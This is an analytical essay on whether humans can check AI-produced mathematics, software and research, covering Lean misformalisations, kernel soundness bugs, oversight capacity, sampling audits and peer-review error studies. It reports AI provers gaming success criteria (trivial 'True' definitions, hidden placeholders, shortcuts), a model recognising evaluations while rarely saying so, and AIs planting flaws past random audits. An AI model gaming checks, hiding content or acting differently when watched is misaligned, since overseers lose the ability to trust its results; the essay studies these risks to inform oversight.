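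Some of the errors come from Lean's conventions. On natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) uses the first convention to build a deliberately misleading theorem. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The altered version requires, in effect, only that the sum of two primes minus the even number equal zero. The primes 3 and 3 then work for 20 and every larger even number, because Lean treats differences such as 6 − 20 as zero. The proof passed all six kernel checks in an online service. Of 999,998 even numbers tested, 3 + 3 equals only one, 6.

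An AI can produce empty statements without any such plan, because they pass the test it is given. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports repeated failures in a project that had AI translate papers into Lean. The first five files were empty but met the original criterion for success. After the project required definitions, the AI defined a "congruent number" as True, which makes every number congruent. After the instructions ruled that out, the AI wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a research swarm, a large group of AI agents working together, in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. Listing the axioms a proof uses does not expose this kind of shortcut, because the proof is valid and the fault is in what it proves.

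### Who should compare the statement with the claim

Browning and colleagues' result suggests that AI systems can find mistakes that careful people miss, but people also find mistakes that AI systems miss. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, describes three wrong statements that survived several rounds of review by the AI working on them. The AI kept failing to complete the proofs and kept proposing larger reorganisations. A person found the cause by constructing counterexamples. It may matter that the AI in *AI4SLT* was judging its own work, while the auditors of the *Annals* statements were examining someone else's.

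*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of AI judges. Its tool finds the likely Lean counterpart of each definition, lemma and theorem in a paper, and a language model then checks whether the two correspond. On 98 items with agreed human labels, the tool was right about 92% of the time with either of two models. That is accurate enough to point readers to suspicious items, but an error rate of about 8% is too high for the tool to replace a human reader.

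*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that no algorithm can correctly translate all mathematical prose into a form a machine can check. Such prose is ambiguous, and the paper proves that resolving its ambiguities in general is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. The theorem covers every possible text, so it does not show how often a good translator will fail on ordinary papers.

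Their more practical point is that an AI asked to translate a written proof into Lean may instead find some other proof that passes. The theorem is then correct, provided its Lean statement is faithful to the written one, but the written argument may still be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues maintain that the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. Such a difference matters to a mathematician who plans to learn the method from the written version, but not to someone who only wants to use the theorem.

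### Placeholders and bugs in the checker

Lean has a placeholder, the word "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof and lets people compile unfinished work. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) lists the axioms behind every compiled proof from three AI provers. For one of them, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, 19 of 44 successes (43%) in one setting on a set of university competition problems depended on the placeholder. These files had compiled cleanly, and a text search for "sorry" had found nothing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues link some of this model's false successes to a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0. Listing the axioms exposes such proofs immediately. A proof that compiles may therefore still be incomplete, but these results don't count against Lean's kernel.

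A proof can also bypass the kernel openly to save time. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) presents a proof that took about 478,000 processor-hours. Compiled programs did much of the calculation, and Lean accepted their results without a kernel check. The proof therefore also depends on Lean's compiler, a C compiler and an arithmetic library. In a test with an outdated compiled program, the same method yielded a proof of False, the statement that is never true. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, does not accept such proofs.

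The kernel can be wrong. A soundness bug is a fault that lets it accept a proof of False, and since every statement follows from False, anything can then be "proved". AI systems found several such bugs in 2026. According to Lean's release notes of July 2026, Patrick Hulin discovered one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd.

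de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how it passed. Lean's kernel generates auxiliary types when it handles certain nested definitions, and some parameters dropped out of these types before anything had checked them. An independent kernel called nanoda did check those parameters, but the week-old version that Kumar used had a different gap, and the proof exploited both. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short proof of False, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

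De Moura, Lean's chief architect, takes the episode as evidence that a second kernel helps, because the false proof needed two unrelated bugs. Paulson (2026) disagrees in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, saying he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel had missed. He would prefer a much simpler kernel, with complicated features built on top of it from basic axioms, as in the older proof assistant HOL Light.

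Two days after Paulson made his point about independent checkers, de Moura reported that a cybersecurity AI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. Lean's release notes of September 2026 describe three more ways to prove False, all of which a researcher at OpenAI had found with internal models. In one, the kernel's result for a query could depend on earlier queries. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from this fault, and nanoda caught both. In another, the kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not infer a term's type, and nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. Separately written kernels can therefore have correlated errors, just as two people can.

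According to the release notes, these three faults need deliberately constructed input, so they matter only for proofs from an untrusted source. This is reassuring for a mathematician who uses Lean to check her own work, but less so for the proposal to accept any AI's output if it comes with a proof, because an AI whose work nobody reads is an untrusted source. So far the false proofs have been easy to recognise. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, which records a wager on the subject, says that anyone who reviewed Kumar's file, including Claude, could see that it cheated. The wager's proposer expects a false proof to survive both AI and human scrutiny within a year.

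### Verified software

A verified program comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems for coordinating several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or produced incorrect results. According to a passage from their paper quoted in Faria (2017), *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, the bugs were in the specifications, in the code connecting the verified part to the rest of the computer, and in auxiliary tools. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols themselves and found none.

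A specification can fail by requiring too little. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, gives the example of whether a request runs at most once. Suppose a customer's payment order gets no reply and her computer sends it again. If the specification does not forbid running the same order twice, a program can charge her twice and still count as correct.

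A test from April 2026 showed a similar pattern in AI-written software. Ten agents had built and verified lean-zip, a program that compresses files. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. That theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged, so the project needed other theorems about the compression method. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that a Claude agent then ran the program about 105 million times on varied inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash the program through its archive reader, which nobody had verified.

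The damage can be much greater when AI agents also write the specification. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a six-week effort in which agents translated CompCert, a verified C compiler, from the proof assistant Rocq into Lean, another proof assistant. The whole project seemed to compile, but the first full audit found that the build had compiled only the top-level file, which included none of the translated parts. The audit also found that 1,091 propositions had been reduced to True, which is trivial to prove. Reviewers then repeatedly examined the definitions in about 166 units of the project. The number of units with a critical fault peaked at 104 and fell to one after eleven broad reviews. *CompCert4Lean* calls the final acceptance an engineering judgement because nobody has proved that the Lean version is equivalent to the original.

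### Reading statements and testing claims about the world

Before relying on a machine-checked theorem, someone has to read its statement and every definition it uses. For the theorem about even numbers, that means the first three lines of the example. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review each statement before anyone tries to prove it, and look for counterexamples to any non-obvious inequality. A stricter method would apply blind re-derivation to the statement alone. A second person would write the statement in Lean from the paper, without seeing the first version, and Lean would then check a proof that the two versions are equivalent. If the second person defined evenness correctly, the version with a 3 could not be proved equivalent to theirs. The method would still fail if both people made the same mistake.

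Lean does not yet have the definitions needed for much of mathematics. Browning and colleagues graded 207 recent *Annals* papers by how hard it would be to write their main theorems in Lean. They put 74 in the two hardest grades and formalised none of those. For the 30 papers in the hardest grade, writing the definitions alone would be a major research project. Until those definitions exist, anyone checking such results has to work from the prose.

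People still have to check claims about the physical world, for a different reason. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer system without valid credentials. A proof of that property would not stop a thief with a stolen password, because the password is valid. A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would need a formal definition of "harmless" and a model of what the molecule does in a human body. Only experiments can show whether the model is accurate. A kernel checks only the deduction, so it would accept a correct proof based on a wrong model.

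## The case that people cannot keep up

After a machine check, people still have to read formal statements and test claims about the world. Sceptics doubt that people can do even this much for AI-produced research in general, let alone re-derive it. Some expect AI systems to produce work that people cannot judge. Others think people could judge the work but will never have the time. Hiring more experts would ease a shortage of time but do little about a lack of ability.

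### Work beyond human judgement

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute now publishes in revised form, that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable". An AGI is an AI with general intelligence, and a "pivotal" act is one drastic enough to end the danger from uncontrolled AI. He reasons that people do not know how to carry out such an act today, so an AI that could show them how would have to know something about the world that they don't. They therefore could not use their own knowledge to work out everything its plan would do. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees a correct design for an air conditioner. That person could study every part and still not know why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physics they have never heard of.

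One step in this argument is doubtful, because people often fail to find a fact that they could easily confirm once told. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some patience, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is an answer. The thirteenth-century reader could also learn the physics, given a good teacher and enough time. A comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* defends Yudkowsky on different grounds, treating time as the main obstacle. The commenter writes that a design for nanotechnology may be understandable in principle, but that people might need months or years to understand it deeply and to be sure that it would affect only its intended targets.

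Yudkowsky's argument also depends on people needing to foresee every effect of an action. That is a fair demand for a plan or a machine that someone will release into the world, but it does not apply to a theorem. A mathematician can determine whether a theorem follows from its axioms without predicting how anyone will use it.

John Wentworth argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that a client's ignorance, like that of someone who orders seven perpendicular red lines, does damage before any checking begins, because it takes some expertise to tell an expert from a confident fraud. People who train or prompt an AI have the same problem, since they will reward whatever looks expert to them. They will also fail to notice bad results, so they cannot improve them by trial and error.

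Wentworth gives the example of someone who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. The model's answer is just the kind of text that usually follows such a question and has nothing to do with the plan, but nobody realises this. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and confirms that it is not trying to deceive anyone, and their boss decides to trust the answer.

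He recommends that the client learn the subject, and he expects even partial expertise to help. This makes him awkward for opponents of the rule to cite, because people who re-derive results learn about the subject. But he doubts that anyone will learn enough in time about AI systems much more capable than people.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called the claim that people could not verify such output probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that the same is true of many tasks, including alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In his talk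 *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike allows for exceptions, such as encrypting a message, which is much easier than breaking the encryption, but maintains that academic research is not one of them.

Work that is easier to check than to produce may still be too hard to check. If a result takes a thousand days to produce and fifty to check, checking is twenty times faster, but someone with only a week still cannot do it. Wentworth thinks this is where he and Christiano disagree. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he guesses that Christiano considers verifying solutions generally easy in some sense, not just easier than finding them.

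Christiano and Leike's reply also gives little support to re-derivation. Checking takes little effort because the checker can use existing work, such as the proof, the data or the tests. A person who re-derives a result blind has to produce it again and loses most of that advantage. If Christiano and Leike are right, careful reading and testing would catch most errors with much less effort. If Yudkowsky is right, nobody could re-derive the most important results. The rule makes most sense for results between these extremes, which people can rebuild but cannot judge reliably by reading.

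How persuasive each side is depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work has a numerical measure of progress, such as a model's error in predicting text. In experimental science and mathematics, people also have to decide which questions matter and what the results mean, but new data or formal methods can settle many of their disputes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and parts of AI safety theory, people think and argue but never see the answer. Carlsmith trusts human judgement least in these fields because their disagreements tend to persist.

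Christiano and Leike have the better case where a good measure or test exists. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated AI researchers had found training methods that reduced common failures, such as deception and flattery, and that the best of these methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. People could compare the methods because there were already benchmarks for each failure. But Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research in general "enormously challenging".

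Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that his team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. He thinks people may not need to solve that problem first, because they only have to build a trustworthy AI that is as good as they are at alignment research, and they will be able to understand its work. He expects many current methods to stop working as they do now once models act in ways people do not understand. His position is much closer to Yudkowsky's than the slogan that judging work is easier than producing it suggests. Their remaining disagreement is largely about whether human-level AI researchers can solve the problem before people lose the ability to follow their work.

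Yudkowsky and Wentworth are more persuasive about conceptual research, plans with wide effects, and any work whose author may want to deceive. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the honest mistake in Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, and someone planting a flaw on purpose would look for one that was harder to spot. Tests can show that a computer chip does its job and still miss a backdoor that opens for a single secret input. To rule out a backdoor, a checker has to show that no such input exists, and checking the work may then no longer be easier than producing it.

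### More research than anyone can read

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much automated research people would have to oversee. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI researchers, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Together they produce roughly

10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 ≈ 10¹² tokens a day.

Suppose also that 1,000 people each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. Together they read about 600 million words a week, or roughly 100 million a day. The AI output is about 10,000 times that. If computing capacity keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year and the number of AI researchers grows with it, the ratio will reach about a million after four years.

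The estimate is rough, but a figure ten times smaller would lead to the same conclusion about reading everything. The estimate is less useful for judging re-derivation, because most of those tokens would be failed attempts, program logs and intermediate reasoning that someone re-deriving a theorem doesn't need. The number of results that people want to use matters more. If an expert needed a month to re-derive each of the 719 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, the whole set would take about 60 years of one expert's work. A large profession could manage that once. If a similar set came out every month, keeping up would take 719 experts working full time.

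Scientific institutions are already under strain. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026) notes that submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 30,709 in 2026. The preprint server arXiv introduced monthly submission limits for each author in 2026, after receiving 40,363 submissions in a single month. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that if anyone can submit work easily and reviewers' capacity grows slowly, reviewers will end up signing off on work without really examining it.

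Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for signs of this in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for contributions with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. These figures suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code. The drop could also have other explanations, such as cleaner code needing fewer comments. The share of contributions that received any human review held steady at about 80% where there was no sign of AI use, but was much lower for accounts that submit code in bulk.

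Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If that is typical, Leike's assurance that people can read an AI researcher's work is true but less reassuring, because many of them will not read it. Lermen adds that people tend to stop double-checking an automated process after its first few results are correct.

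Matthew Carter, writing for Asimov Press, worries more that discoveries will be wasted. Carter describes a "legibility problem" in which AI systems make discoveries using concepts that people do not share, and those discoveries go unused in a mass of output that no institution can absorb. Carter compares this to chess, where grandmasters learn from programs whose moves they cannot always explain. But players can judge a chess program by the games it wins, while a new medical theory may take years to test.

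Carter's example of the diabetes drug metformin complicates the case for requiring understanding. Millions of people have taken it, although researchers still do not fully know how it works. Doctors can rely on it because people tested it at every stage, from animal studies to clinical trials. An AI-designed drug could go through the same trials before anyone understood it. But the trials would take just as long, so they would not help institutions absorb thousands of such drugs at once. Carter wants archives and translation software to make AI findings understandable to people. Anyone who learns a result from such software is doing a guided re-derivation at best, and also has to trust the translation.

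### Re-deriving a sample

An organisation that cannot re-derive every result could re-derive a random sample. Suppose it re-derives 5% of an AI's results, and each re-derivation of a flawed result has an 80% chance of exposing the flaw. The chance of catching any particular flawed result is then 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. If 20 results are flawed, the chance of catching at least one of them is

1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56%.

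If the AI makes the same kind of mistake in 200 results, the chance of catching it at least once is above 99.9%. If only one result is flawed, the chance is 4%, even if every other result depends on it.

Sampling therefore finds frequent errors but misses rare ones. If a sample shows that an AI often leaves out conditions, the organisation can look more closely at the rest of its work, but the sample gives almost no assurance about a particular theorem or program. A larger sample raises the chance of catching a rare flaw only in proportion to the extra work. Even if people re-derived every result, they would catch a single decisive flaw only 80% of the time. Two independent re-derivations of every result would raise that to 96%, but would take 40 times the work of the original sample, and the chance would be lower than 96% if their errors were correlated.

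Bodkin and colleagues make a similar calculation for audits of whether staff understand their own projects. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that an audit always detects a failure. If audits missed one failure in five, the numbers would rise to 21 and 113.

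People can do better by checking the results that other work depends on most, provided they know in advance which these are. A minor lemma may turn out to be important years after its publication. Random selection prevents an AI that wants to plant a flaw from predicting which results people will check. But in the example above, an AI that needs to get only one flaw through would still succeed 96% of the time. Sampling is even less useful for filtering out hidden content, because the 95% of results outside the sample go into use exactly as the AI wrote them, including anything it hid there.

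### Judging the process instead of the result

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A physicist can judge a string theory textbook by reading it. Someone who knows no physics can instead ask who wrote it, whether the authors are respected professors, and whether they had any reason to mislead. Most people's trust in science depends on this second kind of evidence.

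For AI research, Carlsmith mentions two main ways to judge the process. Researchers can study how a system behaves on tasks where they can check its work, and try to predict how it will behave where they can't. They can also examine its internal workings. He warns that such evidence is harder to get for an AI than for a colleague, who people usually have good reason to believe is trying to do honest work.

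An AI that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. Lermen cites an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in which probes of the model's internal workings found signs that it recognised the evaluation in 29% of transcripts. It mentioned this in only about 1% of them. The result weakens conclusions based on good behaviour alone, but it also supports examining a model's internal workings, because the probes detected signs of recognition that readers of the transcripts would mostly have missed.

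Judging the process could replace re-derivation only for catching errors. People would still use the AI's text and code unchanged, so any protection against hidden content would depend on their judgement that the AI would not hide anything.

### AI reviewers and the HAWK attack

AI systems could also review one another's work as fast as they produce it. The best recent evidence for this is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, or method for proving that a message is authentic. HAWK's designers, who include researchers at Leiden and at a Dutch research centre, wanted it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental, but it was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses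 with Claude* (July 2026) announced that the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to find the attack.

According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack halves HAWK's effective key strength, which cryptographers measure as an exponent, so a key that should take about 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take about 2⁶⁴. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the attack exploits a previously unnoticed symmetry in HAWK's lattice, the regular arrangement of points on which the scheme is based. It recovered a complete key for HAWK-256, a version set as a challenge, in under four hours on one server. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers had helped verify the result and withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement.

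Both sides of the dispute about judging and producing can cite this case. Experts who had failed to find the weakness could confirm it once they saw it, as Christiano and Leike would expect. But those experts had spent two years judging the scheme and had judged it wrongly. A reported weakness is easy to check by seeing whether the attack recovers the key. If Claude had reported that HAWK had no weakness, nobody could have checked that in the same way.

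For the same reason, we cannot estimate an AI reviewer's miss rate from HAWK. One success shows that Claude can find a flaw that experts missed, but not how many others it would overlook. The attack also does not apply to the other candidate signature schemes. Because people designed HAWK, the case does not test whether an AI would catch another AI's mistakes, which it might be prone to make itself.

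The researchers also had to insist that Claude keep its targets and look for something worth publishing. Willison (2026) quotes their prompts, which include the remark that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The same announcement included a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes the two results as very different in quality, a judgement that still required someone who knows the field.

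Outside cryptography, many of an AI reviewer's objections would be harder to confirm. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if AI systems divided the job into small tasks and debated the difficult points for them. Expert physicists might be in the same position if the research were superhuman. Lermen raises the problem of circularity, since people would need a reliable, well-aligned AI to oversee alignment research, and building one is among that research's goals.

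### Slowing production to the pace of understanding

Bodkin and colleagues do not accept AI review as a substitute for human understanding until it is shown to be adequate. They propose that independent auditors select a piece of work at an AI company and question the people responsible for it at short notice. Staff would have to explain, without help from an AI, its design, its code and how they reached their conclusions. If they could not, the company would have to stop developing that work and releasing anything that depended on it until they could. Repeated failures could force the company to withdraw earlier releases.

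The audits would not require anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody can yet do that well. They would also accept a group whose members understood different parts, so an error could still go unnoticed, as the missing condition did when two colleagues divided the chord problem. No company has tried the audits yet. Like Etingof's demand for an explanation on the spot, they would require at most a guided re-derivation, and the AI's own code would remain in use.

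A strict version of this policy would limit a company to the results its staff can understand. If they can absorb 50 results a month and their AI systems produce 700, the company would have to leave 650 unused. A competitor without the policy could use all 700. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies in a race may weaken the audits, and think the strongest safeguard would be an outside requirement on every competitor. Carter opposes slowing down and would rather spend the effort on making discoveries understandable. A slower pace would not be enough for Yudkowsky, who argues that people could not check the decisive plan in advance, however long they had before the next one.

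## Does redoing the work catch more errors than reading it?

Re-deriving a result takes far longer than reading it. If people can check only part of what AI systems produce, they need to know whether re-deriving catches more errors. Most of the relevant experiments come from medicine, where researchers have planted mistakes in manuscripts and compared ways of double-checking data and doses.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

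In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers and received 221 reports. On average, a reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Reviewers did no better when the authors' names were hidden or when they had to sign their reports. One group did not know it was in an experiment, and its results did not differ significantly either.

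William Baxt and colleagues published a similar test in the same year. They invented a drug trial, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in the manuscript, and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. Callaham also used a fictitious manuscript and found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws as those they rated poorly.

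*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a larger experiment with about 600 *BMJ* reviewers. The team planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of randomised trials, then sent the reports out several months apart. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing. The team's 2008 paper, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, reports that the average reviewer found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. On average, reviewers therefore missed 71%, 70% and 67% of the major errors.

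The counts may understate what reviewers noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, took part in a *BMJ* test with eight planted errors. She listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. She is sure many other reviewers would have done the same. Schroter and colleagues also suspect some reviewers stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper.

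However, reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, and they found fewer errors. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments that can make the groups differ from the start. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of the rest.

An editor can tolerate these miss rates, because one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper. Reviewers in the control group found an average of only 2.13 of the second paper's nine major errors, but 76% of them recommended rejecting it. Someone who wants to repair an AI's result and then use it has a harder task, because they must find every serious error.

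Training helped a little. Some reviewers attended a full-day workshop and others received a self-teaching package. On the next paper, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors, the package group 3.14 and the control group 2.13. Training therefore lowered the miss rate from 76% to about 66%. Six months later the trained reviewers were still slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for each reviewer's initial performance. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of training and concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines four trials with 616 reviewers and reports no effect of training on the quality of their reviews.

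A review in the *BMJ* experiment took about two hours, so the miss rates are for fairly quick readings by unpaid volunteers who knew that the papers were part of a study. An expert who spends a week on an AI's proof should do better, but we can't tell from the experiments how much better, or how well AI reviewers would do.

### Checking a table or filling it in again

None of these experiments asked anyone to redo the research. The best evidence directly comparing checking with redoing comes from systematic reviews, which gather all the trials of a treatment. Researchers copy the numbers from each article into a table (data extraction) and often combine them into a single estimate through meta-analysis. A second person can check the finished table against the article, which resembles reading someone's derivation, or fill in a new table without seeing the first, which resembles a blind re-derivation.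 After redoing the table, the two people compare their versions and settle any differences.

Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, compared two ways of extracting data from 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. In one pair of reviewers, each person extracted the data independently. In the other pair, one person extracted the data and the other checked it. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017) summarise the results in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*. Checking left about 22% more errors than independent extraction, but independent extraction took an average of 49 minutes longer, an increase of about 50%.

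The extra errors made little difference to the medical conclusions. In six meta-analyses, neither method gave a combined estimate that differed significantly from the one based on the answer key. The experiment was small, with only four people extracting data on one subject. Its answer key came from one extractor whose work an experienced statistician had checked, so if both missed an error, a correct entry would have counted as a mistake.

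A later experiment found almost no advantage in redoing the work. Li (2025), in *Develop, Test, and Disseminate a New Technology to Modernize Data Abstraction*, describes a randomised trial with 52 people in 26 pairs. Each pair included someone who had written at least three published systematic reviews. Every pair worked on six articles, using independent extraction for two and checking for four. New software helped with half of the checking. Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, in *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, reported errors in 17% of entries for both independent extraction and ordinary checking. Independent extraction took 142 minutes per article, against about 90 for checking.

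The final analysis of the same trial found error rates of 15% and 16%. The typical article had 121 entries, so a difference of one percentage point means about one fewer error per article, for most of an hour's extra work. That work may be worthwhile for the figure on which a drug's approval depends, but not for the average age of the patients. Mathes and colleagues suggest having two people extract the most important outcomes independently and spending less effort on the rest.

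Many errors also survive when two people compare their work. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues had 100 people extract data on side effects from published trials. Working alone, these people made errors in 65% of drug trials and 60% of trials of other treatments. Cross-checking lowered these rates by about a third, to 45% and 40%. The team suggests that a third person might also extract the data.

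Redoing probably has so small an advantage here partly because checking a table is already close to redoing it. To confirm that 43 patients had headaches, the checker has to find the number in the article, just as the first person did. A proof is easier to skim, as Thurston admitted he did. Re-deriving a proof could therefore have a larger advantage over reading it, though extraction experiments cannot confirm this.

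### Typing, programming and recalculating

Doing the work twice has a much clearer advantage when the work is simple typing. In *Preventing human error* (2011), Kimberly Barchard and Larry Pace randomly assigned 195 students to type data from 30 sheets once, to type it once and check it by eye, or to type it twice while a computer compared the entries. Students who checked by eye left about thirty times as many errors as those who typed twice, and did not do significantly better than those who typed once without checking.

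Typing data twice works well because someone who hits a wrong key is unlikely to hit the same wrong key again, and a computer reliably reports the mismatch. Data extraction leaves more room for interpretation. Mathes and colleagues point out that many articles describe their methods and results poorly, which makes it harder to choose the right figure. Two people may choose different figures and have to decide who is right, or they may both choose the same wrong one and see no mismatch.

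Drug companies use a similar method to check their analyses of clinical trials. One programmer writes the code that turns the trial's data into tables of results. A second programmer writes another version from the same analysis plan, without looking at the first, and software compares the two sets of results number by number. A mismatch may come from a bug or from a sentence in the plan that the programmers understood differently. Companies seldom publish how many errors this catches, so the fact that many of them do it is only weak evidence that it works.

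The company normally keeps the first programmer's version and uses the second only for comparison. A laboratory that did the same with an AI's code and a person's version might catch accidental bugs, but it would have to keep the person's version to filter out hidden content.

Redoing published calculations exposes many errors that reviewers missed. Mathes and colleagues describe a 2007 project in which Peter Gøtzsche and others re-extracted the data for two randomly chosen trials from each of 27 published meta-analyses. In 63% of the meta-analyses, at least one of the two trials had an error. The team then redid ten of the faulty meta-analyses in full and got a noticeably different combined result in seven. Mathes and colleagues also describe a project in which one statistician checked the data in a set of systematic reviews and found errors in half of them. All of these errors changed a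 summary figure, but none changed a review's conclusions.

Michèle Nuijten and colleagues did the same kind of recalculation on a far larger scale in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology* (2016). They used statcheck, a program that finds statistical tests in published papers and recomputes the results. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size), and a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. The first two numbers determine the p-value, so a program can check it without the original data.

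Suppose a paper reports t(28) = 1.80 and p = 0.03. The correct two-sided p-value is about 0.08. Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so the paper has reported a significant result when its own figures show otherwise.

Nuijten and colleagues checked more than 250,000 p-values from eight major psychology journals. About half of the papers contained at least one p-value that did not match its reported test statistic and degrees of freedom. In about one paper in eight, a mismatch may have changed whether a result counted as significant. Reviewers had passed all of these papers, although checking a p-value with a statistical calculator takes less than a minute.

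But statcheck only checks whether the three numbers are consistent. When they are not, it cannot identify which one is wrong, and it does not detect bad experimental design. It would miss biased randomisation, the planted error that *BMJ* reviewers caught most often, because a p-value can be calculated correctly from faulty data. In empirical research, someone still has to read how the data were produced, even after others have redone all the arithmetic.

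### Compulsory double-checking in hospitals

The rule for AI research would make re-derivation compulsory. Many hospitals have long had a similar rule, which requires two nurses to check certain medicines before a child receives them.

The second nurse is supposed to work independently. Suppose a doctor prescribes 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight for a child who weighs 12 kilograms. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and calculates the dose of 180 milligrams alone. In what researchers call a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for instance by saying "180 milligrams" and asking for confirmation.

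In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of those and left the check incomplete or skipped it for 6.5%. Only 36 doses (1%) received an independent check.

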